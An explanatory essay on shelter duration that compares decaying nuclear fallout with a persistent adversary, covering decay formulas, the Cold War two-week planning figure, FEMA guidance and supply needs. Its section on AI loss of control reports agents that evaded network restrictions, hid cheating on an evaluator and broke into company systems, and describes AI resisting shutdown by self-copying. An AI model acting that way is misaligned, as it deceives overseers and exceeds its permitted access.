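# How long to stay in a shelter: fallout that decays compared with an adversary that stays

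## Why does the length of a shelter stay depend on the kind of threat?

How long people must be able to stay in a shelter depends on what they are hiding from, and most of the shelter's design depends on the length of the stay. People in a fallout shelter wait behind thick walls or a layer of earth for the radiation left by a nuclear explosion to weaken. Radioactivity dies away through "a natural process which cannot be altered", according to the Office of Civil Defense's *Shelter Management Textbook* (1967), a course book for the civilians who were to run public shelters in the United States. Neither the people inside nor an enemy can change the rate of decay. An adversary, by contrast, can change what it does in response to what the people in the shelter have done. A group hiding from an army, or from AI systems that had escaped human control and stayed in charge, could not count on the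 danger fading by itself.

### Fallout, and what a shelter does about it

When a nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the rising cloud draws up large amounts of soil and debris, some of which melts or vaporises. As the cloud cools, radioactive elements from the explosion become part of these particles, which drift back to earth as fallout. Fallout looks like sand or dirt and gathers on roofs and roads. The larger particles land closest to the explosion, and the dangerous area from a single weapon can stretch several hundred miles downwind. American shelters were meant to protect against early fallout, which lands within 24 hours. Fallout that lands months or years later is mainly a danger to people who eat or drink it.

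Most of the harm from early fallout comes from gamma rays, which resemble X-rays and pass through walls and bodies, damaging living cells. The dose is the total radiation a person receives, which the textbook gives in roentgens (R), and the dose rate is how fast it arrives, in roentgens per hour (R/hr). The Office of Civil Defense compares them to a car's odometer and speedometer. The harm depends on the dose rate as well as the dose. By the textbook's figures, about 600 R received within three days would probably kill almost everyone exposed, while the same dose spread evenly over a year would cause no serious illness, though it might have some longer-term effects.

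A shelter lowers the dose rate by keeping people at a distance from the particles and by putting mass in the path of the rays, so eight inches of concrete protect better than four. The protection factor, which combines both effects, is the dose rate on an open, flat, equally contaminated surface divided by the dose rate inside. In 1967 the federal government was stocking shelters that had a protection factor of 40 or more.

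A fallout shelter protects people by reducing their dose while the radiation outside decays. Without the decay, shielding would only delay the injury. Suppose the dose rate outdoors stayed at 100 R/hr. People behind a protection factor of 40 would receive 2.5 R every hour, or 60 R a day, and would reach 420 R after a week. A dose of that size, received quickly, kills about half of those exposed. Fallout, however, approximately follows the textbook's seven-ten rule, under which the dose rate drops tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. If the rate were 100 R/hr one hour after the explosion and then fell this way, people in the same shelter would receive only about 9 R in their first two weeks.

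The word "shelter" means a place to wait out a danger that people expect to pass. The textbook says the manager's mission is to "return as many shelterees as possible to the postattack world", fit to help rebuild it, and treats the manager as a stand-in for local government until organised government can resume. In this plan, people return to a world that is badly damaged but still has other people in it and some authority trying to run it.

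A refuge is meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and help civilisation recover afterwards, and its occupants may have to begin that recovery themselves. The same concrete room could serve as a shelter or a refuge, depending on what its planners assume about the outside. People in a shelter can rely on stores, hospitals and governments that survived elsewhere, whereas people in a refuge may have to bring their own seed, tools and skills.

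### Loss of control, and control that lasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents. It defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight by, for example, hiding what they do or preventing a shutdown. It distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful.

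The definition doesn't specify what happens to people. The report describes outcomes of varying severity. Some experts it cites take the marginalisation or extinction of humanity seriously, while others think these outcomes are implausible. Extinction is one possible outcome, and the question of how long to stay in a shelter arises only in the others.

Severity and duration are separate, though writers do not always distinguish them. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates loss-of-control scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The paper also finds that existing definitions disagree on persistence. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas several other documents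 describe a situation with no clear way to regain control. "Strict" loss of control, the gravest of the paper's three categories, ranks highest on both scales and amounts to human extinction.

The important scenarios for shelter planning are those in which the threat is highly persistent but people survive. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. He notes that scenarios where control cannot be regained would continue indefinitely but need not end in extinction or even catastrophe. They could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

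To keep control, rather than just escape human control briefly, an AI system would have to go on running despite attempts to shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to new machines or by deterring the people trying to stop it. It would also need physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds that an advanced system would need to function on a global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. The system would therefore have to keep enough of this infrastructure working while people were unable to take it back.

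Such control might last longer than human rule usually does. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention and the ageing and death of rulers among past sources of instability. An AI system does not age as people do, although its hardware wears out and someone or something must replace it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a government run by people could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and so entrench itself for an extremely long time. Both arguments concern what is possible, and neither estimates how long an AI regime would last. The definition of loss of control also includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly", and in those cases people could still win it back.

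No one has established how likely the whole situation is, either. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities that loss of control would require. Between May and July of that year, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. It adds that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

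The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition could cover an episode lasting hours. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding how long to stay in a shelter, because it includes the difficulty of recovery.

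Older experiments support the same conclusion as the incident, but more weakly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### Three patterns of danger over time

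The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, such as a death or the breakdown of a pump. How much a longer stay adds to the danger depends on whether this rate stays constant or falls. If a shelter's occupants face a steady 1 per cent chance of being killed each day, they have an 87 per cent chance of surviving two weeks but less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving a year. If the daily chance instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every day, they have an 81 per cent chance of surviving either two weeks or a year, because almost all of the risk falls in the first week. The sum of the daily chances never exceeds 20 per cent in the second case, but it grows without limit in the first.

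Fallout roughly follows the halving pattern, though its decay slows over time. People sheltering from it need to get through the worst period, and conditions outside become safer each day they wait. They can estimate how long to stay from radiation measurements.

Other dangers last but do not react to what people do. A minefield can remain deadly for decades, so waiting a month does little good, but the mines do not move when someone maps them, and a path that was safe yesterday is very probably safe today. People cannot outwait this kind of danger, but they can learn about it, and what they learn stays useful. Some kinds of loss of control might belong here. Gruetzemacher separates accidental cases, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial ones. In the accidental cases, the harm may continue until people break the connections between the systems,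 but nothing is working against the repair.

In the remaining pattern, the danger comes from a persistent adversary, an agent that remains active after the first disaster and can search, adapt and respond to what survivors do. The hazard rate depends partly on the survivors' own behaviour, so a path that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today because someone used it. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

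A reactive danger is not always greater than one that decays. An adversary might never look for a particular group, or might stop looking, and the hazard would then be low for a long time. But the people inside could not work this out from a decay curve, and the hazard might jump after months of quiet.

American planners in the Cold War relied on the danger that fades. In 1961 Congress voted more than $169 million for shelters, as ORAU's *The history of fallout shelters in the United States* recounts, and the supplies that followed included food and water for two weeks. The textbook calls the level of radiation the major determinant of how long people stay, and that expectation runs through its advice on other matters. One circumstance in which a manager might let people into a full shelter, for instance, is when all the signs point to a short stay. If water runs low, the manager weighs the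 dose that a team would receive on the trip against the need for water. Nothing in that calculation allows for the possibility that the trip itself might make the outside more dangerous, and for fallout there was no need to. (The country that had dropped the bombs was of course an adversary too, and a further attack could have laid down fresh fallout. The radiation already on the ground would still have gone on decaying.)

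If a threat does not fade as fallout does, planners have to reconsider each part of the shelter plan. They can no longer work out how much food and water to store by multiplying a daily ration by a known number of days. They need to know whether the group could produce or recover what it uses, and how quickly its equipment would fail.

The same problem is more urgent for air. Open-loop life support uses up stores or outside air and discards the waste, while closed-loop life support turns waste back into air, water or food. An open-loop system is simpler, but people may not be able to depend on it for long if they cannot safely open a vent or go out for supplies. A closed-loop system needs power, which they may not be able to generate without giving away their position.

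Every shelter also needs an exit criterion, an observation from which the people inside can conclude that it is safe enough to leave. For fallout, the criterion is a dose rate, which a trained volunteer can read from a hand-held meter. It is less clear what observation would show that an adversary had gone, or whether the adversary could stage that observation while still there.

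## Where did the two-week figure come from, and when is it too short?

The two-week figure comes from a rule about radioactive decay and a decision about supplies. Under the seven-ten rule, the dose rate from fallout drops a thousandfold in 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 hours, just over 14 days. After the attacks that American planners studied, that drop would have made it tolerable to go outside in most of the country. The government was also already stocking shelters for two weeks, and at least one official calculation used the figure for that reason. Two weeks was too short in the most heavily contaminated places, where people would have had to keep sleeping in the shelter, clear the ground around it, or move away.

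### Why fallout fades fast at first and slowly later

A single radioactive isotope (one form of an element) loses the same fraction of its activity in each equal period of time. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so half remains after eight days and a quarter after sixteen. Fallout is a mixture of many isotopes. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Glasstone and Dolan (1977) count over 300 isotopes of 36 elements, most of them radioactive. American civil defence documents of the 1960s gave a less exact figure of nearly 200 radioactive "elements". The isotopes' half-lives range from seconds or less to many years.

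Short-lived isotopes produce most of the radiation at first because more of their atoms decay each second, but they also run out first. Most of the radiation at any moment therefore comes from isotopes with half-lives comparable to the age of the fallout, and the mixture decays more and more slowly as it ages.

A rough calculation shows how such a mixture can produce a simple rule. For the kind of decay most common in fallout, an atom's chance of decaying per second, λ, rises very roughly as the fifth power of the energy released. If those energies are spread evenly across the mixture, the number of atoms that start with a given λ is proportional to λ^−0.8. The number of decays per second from these atoms at time t is proportional to λ^−0.8 times λ, the rate at which each atom decays, times e^(−λt), the fraction of atoms still left. Adding this up over all values of λ gives a total proportional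 to t^−1.2.

The calculation ignores that many atoms in fallout decay several times in succession. The dose also depends on the energy of the gamma rays, not only on how many atoms decay. So the exponent of 1.2 is a convenient approximation that real fallout may not follow closely.

Planners wrote the approximation as

R(t) = R1 × t^−1.2

where t is the number of hours since the explosion, R(t) is the dose rate at that time and R1 is the dose rate at one hour. Seven raised to the power 1.2 is about 10.3, so seven times the age means roughly a tenth of the dose rate. The Office of Civil Defense's textbook of 1967 works through a place where the rate is 300 R/hr one hour after the explosion. It falls to about 30 R/hr at seven hours, 3 R/hr at two days and 0.3 R/hr at two weeks. (Using the exponent instead of the rule of thumb gives 29, 2.8 and 0.27.)

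The dose rate halves each time the age of the fallout increases by a factor of about 1.8. This takes another 47 minutes starting one hour after the explosion, but another 11 days starting at two weeks. People who find that the rate is still twice what they can accept after two weeks therefore have a long wait ahead, even though the worst of the danger has passed.

### How the dose adds up

To find the dose, planners add up the dose rate over the time people are exposed. Integrating the formula from time t1 to time t2 gives

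Dose = 5 × R1 × (t1^−0.2 − t2^−0.2)

The 5 is 1 divided by 0.2. The same formula appears in the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency's *Radiological Defense* (1974), a textbook for the officials who were to measure fallout and advise on it, together with a table of the powers so that readers could do the sums by hand. Applied to the case of 300 R/hr, it gives these doses for the first two weeks:

| Period after the explosion | Dose in the open (R) | Dose behind a protection factor of 40 (R) |
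|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 to hour 7 | 480 | 12 |
| Hour 7 to hour 24 | 220 | 6 |
| Day 1 to day 7 | 260 | 6 |
| Day 7 to day 14 | 70 | 2 |
| Total | 1,030 | 26 |

Someone in the open would receive nearly half of the two-week dose in the first six hours of the period and about two-thirds by the end of the first day. The total is far above the level that would probably kill almost everyone exposed. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 would reduce it to about 26 R. The Office of Civil Defense expected short-term doses below 50 R to have no obvious effect, except possibly minor blood changes.

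The figures for the open are too high for most real situations, partly because they assume that all the fallout has landed by the end of the first hour. In *Fallout Radiation Exposure Control*, Greene (1965) calculates that with a steady wind of 25 miles per hour, fallout would take about four hours to begin reaching a place 100 miles downwind. If it all landed then, and the R1 calculated back from later readings were still 300 R/hr, the two-week dose in the open would be about 670 R. Jack Greene worked in the postattack research division of the Office of Civil Defense, and his paper was one of the first on what people should do after leaving a shelter.

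The protection factor also assumes perfectly smooth, endless ground, which exists nowhere. Rough ground and nearby buildings block some of the rays, and Greene reports that ordinary outdoor places typically had a protection factor of about 1.5. The dose rate outside a shelter rated at 100 would therefore be about 67 times the rate inside, or perhaps only half that near buildings. This is one reason he warns against using the ratings after an attack, when people would have instruments to read.

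Some of the dose also comes after the two weeks. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that fallout delivers about 7 per cent of its total dose more than 500 hours (about three weeks) after the explosion. For the place with 300 R/hr at one hour, that is nearly 200 R in the open. Spread over years, it would do far less immediate harm than the same dose received within a few days.

### How two weeks became the planning figure

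By November 1963 the Defense Department had spent two years simulating nuclear attacks of many kinds and sizes, partly to plan for civil emergencies and partly to judge its own strategy and weapons. The Office of Civil Defense's *Department of Defense Fallout Shelter Program* (1963) presents results for a simulated attack on cities, industry and military targets. More than 5,000 megatons explode on target, with about 65 per cent of the attack in surface bursts, which produce heavy local fallout. Two maps show where the fallout would land, one using the winds of a particular spring day and the other using those of an autumn day.

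The maps divide the affected country into three bands by how long people would need to stay in shelter: the first day or two in the lightest band, two days to a week in the middle one, and one to two weeks in the darkest. With average winds, lethal or dangerous fallout would cover about 75 per cent of the land. In a similar simulated attack, 60 per cent of the population faced lethal levels of radiation and another 25 per cent faced dangerous levels. Different winds could have carried fallout to virtually all of the places that escaped it on one map.

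These maps supported a two-week stock of supplies, but they probably did not prompt it. By the time the results appeared, the government had already committed $123 million from its 1962 and 1963 budgets to stocks for 50 million people. Greene writes that he used a two-week stay in his own calculations because it was "the nominal period" for which the public shelters were being stocked. He adds that people would often need a much shorter stay.

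The figure then became a default. The Office of Civil Defense's textbook recommended two weeks as an initial estimate for shelter managers who had to predict the length of the stay before they had enough radiation readings. This was sensible advice for a manager who had to start rationing water on the first evening, but the manager was supposed to replace the estimate as readings came in.

Later official advice was less exact. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, puts the dangerous period at a few days to several weeks. It concludes that a shelter must be able to support its occupants for at least that long. For the worst-hit places, several weeks is a more accurate estimate than two weeks.

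### What counted as safe enough to leave

For a shelter manager, "safe to leave" meant that the dose rate outside had become tolerable for certain daily activities, even if some radiation remained. The Office of Civil Defense's 1967 textbook sets out five levels for managers who could not get instructions from outside. The two right-hand columns below show when two places would pass through each level, according to the t^−1.2 formula.

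| Dose rate outside (R/hr) | What people could do | Place with 300 R/hr at one hour | Place with 1,000 R/hr at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | Move only to escape death or serious injury, or to reach a much better shelter minutes away | Until hour 2.5 | Until hour 7 |
| 10 to 100 | Go out for a few minutes, for tasks that cannot wait another day | Hour 2.5 to hour 17 | Hour 7 to day 2 |
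| 2 to 10 | Go out for less than an hour a day, taking turns | Hour 17 to day 3 | Day 2 to day 7 |
| 0.5 to 2 | Go out for up to a few hours a day, for essential purposes | Day 3 to day 9 | Day 7 to day 23 |
| Under 0.5 | Go out without special precautions, but sleep in the shelter | After day 9 | After day 23 |

If people can leave once the dose rate falls to 0.5 R/hr, two weeks is just long enough for a place that had about 540 R/hr one hour after the explosion. With 300 R/hr at one hour, they could leave after about nine days, with supplies to spare. With 1,000 R/hr, they would need to stay a little over 23 days. Doubling the contamination lengthens the wait by almost 80 per cent.

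In the worst places the wait would be much longer. In one of Greene's examples, the rate is 14,300 R/hr one hour after the explosion, and the formula gives about seven months before it falls to 0.5 R/hr. He expected only small parts of the country to receive fallout that heavy, even in a heavy attack, but for people living there, two weeks of food and water would not have been enough.

The limit of 0.5 R/hr is also a choice. Someone who spent 24 hours outdoors at that rate would receive 12 R, which explains the advice to keep sleeping in the shelter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now uses a stricter limit, 0.01 R/hr, for the outer edge of the "hot zone" in its *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*. Inside that line, officials may still have to consider measures such as restrictions on food. By the t^−1.2 formula, the place with 300 R/hr at one hour would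 remain in the hot zone for about seven months, although the 1967 limits would have let people work outside there from the ninth day.

The dose a person would receive after a given meter reading also depends on how old the fallout is. If the meter shows 2 R/hr a day after the explosion, a person who stayed outdoors for the next seven days would receive about 80 R. If it shows 2 R/hr a week after the explosion, that person would receive nearly 220 R, because older fallout decays more slowly. The Office of Civil Defense textbook therefore allowed managers to relax the limits for young fallout and told them to tighten the limits for old fallout.

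### Leaving part-time and cleaning the ground

Greene assumed that people would do more than wait for the contamination outside to decay, which is the only option the table covers. He defined the shelter period as the time when people have to stay inside essentially all day, with a nominal maximum of 14 days. After that, he expected people to control their exposure by using the shelter part-time, cleaning the places they needed, or moving to a less contaminated area.

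Greene bases his argument on how the body recovers from radiation. Under the method he used, 10 per cent of any radiation injury is permanent, and the body repairs the rest at 2.5 per cent a day. Most people could look after themselves as long as their unrepaired dose stayed below about 200 R. Greene argues that by the end of two weeks in an adequate shelter, the body is repairing injury faster than new radiation causes it. People who were going to fall ill from radiation would already have received most of the dose responsible, even if they did not yet feel sick. People whose shelter was good enough to prevent radiation sickness during the first two weeks should therefore no longer need to stay in it full-time.

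He tested this on the place with 14,300 R/hr at one hour, supposing that the fallout arrived at one hour and that the shelter had a protection factor of 1,000. To stay below the sickness level afterwards, people would have to keep their average exposure over the day to a fourteenth of what they would receive on the ideal open surface. If T is the number of hours spent outside each day, then

(24 − T)/1,000 + T/1.5 = 24/14

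and T comes to about two and a half hours.

Greene allows more time outside than the textbook does. The formula gives an outdoor dose rate there of about 9 R/hr after two weeks, after adjusting for rough ground and buildings, and the 1967 table allows less than an hour a day at that rate. The two differ because Greene was calculating how much exposure people could accept without falling ill, whereas the textbook's general advice was to keep the dose as low as practicable. He acknowledges that people could use the same methods to stay well below the sickness level. His case shows that people could have worked outside in such a place, but it doesn't show that they should have done so if they had a choice.

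Decontamination could shorten the wait. Greene uses "denial time" to mean how long people must wait before they can do something, such as run a food-processing plant, without exceeding an acceptable dose. He cites an analysis in which reducing the radiation level tenfold cut the denial time by a factor of between 7 and 20. Decontamination could reduce a wait of up to about three months to less than nine days.

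Decontamination was possible because fallout behaves like sand. Crews could move it with street sweepers, fire hoses and road graders, without special chemicals. They would not have to clear a whole city, because on real ground about half of the radiation reaching a person comes from within roughly 25 feet. Clearing a circle of that radius would halve the dose rate at its centre. But the crews would receive a dose themselves, and the material would remain radioactive wherever they dumped it. Greene therefore treated decontamination as a way to recover useful places sooner, and advised against relying on it in the first few days or as a substitute for a good shelter.

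He generally advised against evacuating in the first hours or day or so, when the trip could give people a large dose and they might not yet know which areas were safer. If they later had to walk out through fallout, a group of 20 who stayed close together would halve their average dose by shielding one another.

When two weeks was too short, the plan was still workable because people could go out briefly for food and water, clean a car park or a road, and return to sleep behind concrete.

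### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The formula describes a fixed quantity of fallout from one explosion, or from several close together in time, so it doesn't apply while particles are still landing. In Greene's example, fallout begins three hours after the explosion and continues for about three more. Someone who took a reading midway and projected it forward could badly underestimate the later dose rate. Wind and rain can also move the particles afterwards, making one place safer and another more dangerous.

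Two weeks can be too short if there is a second attack. Suppose two explosions ten days apart each leave fallout that gives 300 R/hr one hour after its own explosion. People who knew only about the first would expect roughly 0.3 R/hr on day 14. The actual rate would be about 1.5 R/hr, and it would not fall below 0.5 R/hr until about day 22, so two weeks of supplies would run out about eight days too early. The error from counting only the first explosion can be large whenever explosions more than 24 hours apart contaminate the same place. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency advised people in that situation to measure the age of the fallout from the latest explosion.

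Even with one explosion, the exponent varies. According to the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, fitting the decay observed after real tests has required values between about 0.9 and 2.2. If an exponent of 0.9 held throughout, a place with 300 R/hr at one hour would take about 51 days to reach 0.5 R/hr, compared with about 18 hours for an exponent of 2.2. Neither value is likely to hold for that long, but the range helps explain why the agency, which considered 1.2 satisfactory for planning, warned that predictions of actual fallout from any fixed exponent were almost certain to be grossly inaccurate.

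Part of the variation comes from the weapon. Neutrons from the explosion make some of the weapon's materials radioactive, and Glasstone and Dolan note that these can supply up to 40 per cent of the activity of the weapon debris between 20 hours and two weeks after the explosion. The mixture also changes with distance, because some elements condense early onto large particles that land nearby, while others condense later onto smaller ones that travel further.

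The agency therefore told its officials to rely on repeated readings at the same spot. They were to wait until the dose rate had been falling for at least two or three hours, and then forecast no further ahead than the time it had already been falling. By that standard, officials could not have forecast the dose rate on day 14 until about the end of the first week.

At late times the rule instead overestimates the dose rate. Glasstone and Dolan consider it accurate to within about 25 per cent for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months. After that, the dose rate falls much faster than the rule predicts. The calculated wait of seven months at Greene's worst-hit place may therefore be somewhat too long, but the actual wait would still be far longer than two weeks.

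### Why current American guidance begins with one day

FEMA now advises people to stay in an adequate shelter for the first 24 hours where possible, and then plans for officials to evacuate contaminated areas in stages. The best length of stay can range from a few hours to several days. This advice is in the third edition of the guidance, which FEMA still presented as current in December 2024.

Fallout gives off more than half of its energy in the first hour, and after 24 hours its dose rate is about one forty-fifth of the rate at one hour. That physics has not changed since 1963, but planners now have a much smaller attack in mind. FEMA's guidance is based mainly on a single 10-kiloton explosion at ground level in a city, although it also considers explosions of up to 100 kilotons. The attack mapped in 1963 was at least 500,000 times larger than the 10-kiloton case.

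After one small explosion, people can leave the contaminated area. The zone with more than 10 R/hr might extend for tens of miles at first and shrink to a mile or two within a day. Neighbouring towns would still have hospitals, fuel and spare beds, and FEMA expects substantial federal help to begin arriving within one to three days. In the hypothetical attack of 1963, by contrast, dangerous fallout would have covered most of the country, so many evacuees would have had nowhere better to go.

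In the 300 R/hr case, waiting one day and then leaving can be better than either leaving early or staying for two weeks. Suppose people are in a basement with a protection factor of 10, and reaching clean ground takes an hour in the open. Counting from hour three, a person who left immediately would receive about 67 R on the way. Someone who waited until hour 24 would receive about 47 R, with 41 R in the basement and 6 R on the way. Someone who stayed in the basement until day 14 would receive about 74 R. In an ordinary house with a protection factor of 3, waiting until hour 24 and then leaving would give a total dose of about 143 R, so leaving at hour three would be better, but only for someone who already knew the way to clean ground. Waiting longer than a day could be right in a better shelter, or if the journey were longer and more dangerous.

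FEMA makes exceptions to the 24 hours of sheltering for urgent threats. If a fire is approaching or a building may collapse, people may have to leave within the first 12 hours despite the radiation. Otherwise, FEMA advises against any evacuation until officials have basic information about where the fallout is and how strong it is. Unlike the two-week figure, which depended on supplies in the shelter, the one-day figure depends on outside help, so it would be a poor guide in a war that left most places contaminated.

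### Dangers that last longer but do not react

Fallout from fission is unusual because it fades so much within days. Some other dangers last for years even if no adversary prolongs them.

Radioactive cobalt is the simplest comparison. Weapon designers can "salt" a bomb by adding an element that the explosion will make radioactive. Glasstone and Dolan mention salting as a way to trace fallout in tests, but a bomb salted with ordinary cobalt could also contaminate land with cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about 5.3 years. Because cobalt-60 is a single isotope, its activity falls by the same fraction every year, and a thousandfold drop takes ten half-lives, or about 53 years. Fission fallout drops that much between one hour and two weeks after the explosion.

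If radiation measures 10 R/hr one day after an explosion, it would fall to the textbook's limit of 0.5 R/hr by about day 12 if it came from ordinary fallout, but would take about 23 years if it came from cobalt-60 alone. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 would not be enough against the cobalt-60, since the people inside would receive about 6 R a day, or roughly 2,000 R in the first year.

The harm such a weapon could do is limited. Long-lived atoms decay slowly, so it takes far more of them to produce the same initial dose rate, and an attacker would need a great deal of cobalt to contaminate a large area as intensely as fresh fallout does. People who could leave or scrape away the contaminated soil would also have little reason to wait for decades. Their stay would depend on how soon they could travel safely or clear enough land to live on. The half-life would set the length of the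 stay only for people who could do neither.

The main danger in a nuclear winter is famine, which a shelter's thick walls would do little to prevent. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain does not wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight. Researchers disagree about how much soot a given war would put there. In climate models with large amounts of it, the cold and the loss of harvests last for years. People could go out once the fallout had decayed, but they might find no crops growing, and how long they had to survive would depend on how quickly the soot settled and farming recovered. Two weeks of food would cover only a tiny part of that time.

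A sealed group could be safe from an engineered pathogen as long as nobody brought the infection in. If the pathogen spread only between people, the danger outside might end when the outbreak ran out of people to infect. An animal host or spores in the soil could keep the pathogen going for much longer. British scientists contaminated Gruinard Island, off the coast of Scotland, with anthrax during the Second World War, and the government declared it safe only in 1990, after workers had treated the ground with formaldehyde. A vaccine could end the stay sooner, even if the pathogen were still present outside.

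Mirror bacteria might be harder to outlast. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Biologists who warn against making them fear that immune systems might not recognise them, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. If so, and if the bacteria could feed and multiply outdoors, the danger might grow while people waited. How long people had to stay would then depend on when someone found a treatment, or a way to keep people and their crops permanently apart from the bacteria.

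Pathogens and mirror bacteria could evolve, so they are not as inert as fallout or a minefield. But they would not search for a particular shelter, or keep away from its door until the people inside thought it was safe to open.

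## How do needs for food, water and air change when the stay has no end date?

American public shelters of the 1960s relied on stored food and water and on outside air. This could work because people can get by for two weeks on far less food than they need, and most equipment lasts that long without repair. A group with no date for leaving would have to grow food and find or recycle water. If it could not safely draw in outside air, it would also have to make oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. Small groups have recycled nearly all their air and water for months at a time, and in one case for a year, but each still took something from outside.

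### Food

In November 1963, the Office of Civil Defense was spending $2.42 on supplies for each place in a public shelter. Wheat biscuits and a carbohydrate supplement, 10,000 food calories in all, cost $1.17. Water containers cost 44 cents, medical kits 25 cents, radiation instruments 18 cents and sanitation kits 17 cents. The other 21 cents went to storage and transport.

Over two weeks, 10,000 calories comes to about 714 a day, less than a third of the 2,500 that a moderately active adult needs. Planners could accept so little because, according to the Office of Civil Defense's 1967 textbook, healthy people should be able to survive the stay with no food at all. That assumption was safe, since the ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lived for 46 to 73 days without food. The Office stocked biscuits anyway because people would need their strength for recovery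 work afterwards, some of the old and the sick might not withstand two weeks of fasting, and a manager who failed to provide meals might lose control of the shelter.

In effect, body fat had to supply the calories missing from the ration. Someone who needs 2,500 calories a day and eats 714 falls short by about 25,000 calories in two weeks, roughly the energy in 3 kg of fat. Most adults can spare that much, but on the same ration an adult with 10 kg of fat to spare would use it up in about six weeks. This estimate is rough because people who sit still need fewer calories and a starving body burns muscle as well as fat.

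Managers also needed an end date to set the ration in the first place. The textbook told them to count the people, count the food and estimate the length of the stay. The calculation is

daily ration = stock ÷ (people × days)

with something held back in case the stay ran long. If nobody can estimate the number of days, the formula gives no answer. A cautious manager could halve the ration to double the time, but only until it reached the least that people can live on. So a fixed stock has a maximum life, however carefully the group divides it. For one person eating 2,500 calories a day, the two-week stock of 1963 would last four days.

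A year at 2,500 calories a day takes 912,500 calories, or about 91 times the two-week stock. At the 1963 price, the food alone would have cost about $107 a person, or about $5.3 billion for the 50 million people whose supplies the government had funded. The Office of Civil Defense put the federal cost of fallout protection for the entire country at $2.35 billion.

People could not have lived on biscuits for a year anyway, because without vitamin C they would develop scurvy within a few months. Packaged food also has a limited shelf life. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018), a reference work for spacecraft engineers, distinguishes packaged food that keeps for less than a year and a half from food that keeps for up to five years. Dry grain and beans can last much longer in containers that keep out air and moisture.

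Some shelters hold much larger stocks. Beckstead (2014), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, cites 4.5 months of food in Switzerland's communal bunkers and a company whose shelters are meant to support people for six months to five years. He adds that American nuclear submarines, with crews of over 100, can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Submarines make their own oxygen and fresh water, so food usually limits how long they can stay down. All these stocks eventually run out, but a large one gives people time to start producing food.

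They would need that time because no crop would be ready to eat when the shelter closes. A group that can harvest wheat every three months would need at least six months of stored food to survive the complete failure of one crop. That is 450,000 calories a person, or 45 times the 1963 stock. Growing wheat underground would also take a great deal of electricity for lamps.

### Water

The 14 quarts of water per person allowed one quart a day, a little less than a litre. The Office of Civil Defense considered this enough to survive on if the temperature stayed close to 68–72°F (20–22°C), people avoided hard work and salty food, and nobody had an illness or injury, such as diarrhoea or burns, that raised their need for water. Without water, a large part of the shelter's population would die within four or five days. Each steel drum held two weeks' water for five people and became a toilet once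 it was empty. This open-loop life support worked as long as everyone left before the last drum was full of waste.

Those conditions would not hold in a long stay, because people who grow food and repair machines sweat, and eventually someone falls ill. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a technical brief on keeping crews alive in spacecraft, sets a minimum of 2.5 litres of drinking water a day for each person. That is about 910 litres a year, which is 69 times the shelter stock and would fill about 14 of the drums.

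*Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) calculates that a spacecraft must supply 5.03 kg of water per person per day, or more than 1.8 tonnes a year. This covers drinking, food preparation, washing, flushing the toilet and making oxygen.

A group on Earth may not have to store or recycle as much water as a crew in space. A good well can supply people for decades, and the 1967 textbook mentions wells that owners might dig with a shelter in mind. The group would still need a working pump and would have to keep its sewage out of the groundwater, but with a well, water is a far smaller problem than food. Recycling becomes necessary where there is no safe source or nowhere to send the waste.

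### Air from outside

By NASA's 2018 reference values, an astronaut uses 0.82 kg of oxygen a day and breathes out 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide weighs more because it contains carbon from food. The body gives off about 92 molecules of it for every 100 molecules of oxygen it takes in, and each weighs 44/32 as much as a molecule of oxygen, so

0.82 × 0.92 × 44/32 = 1.04

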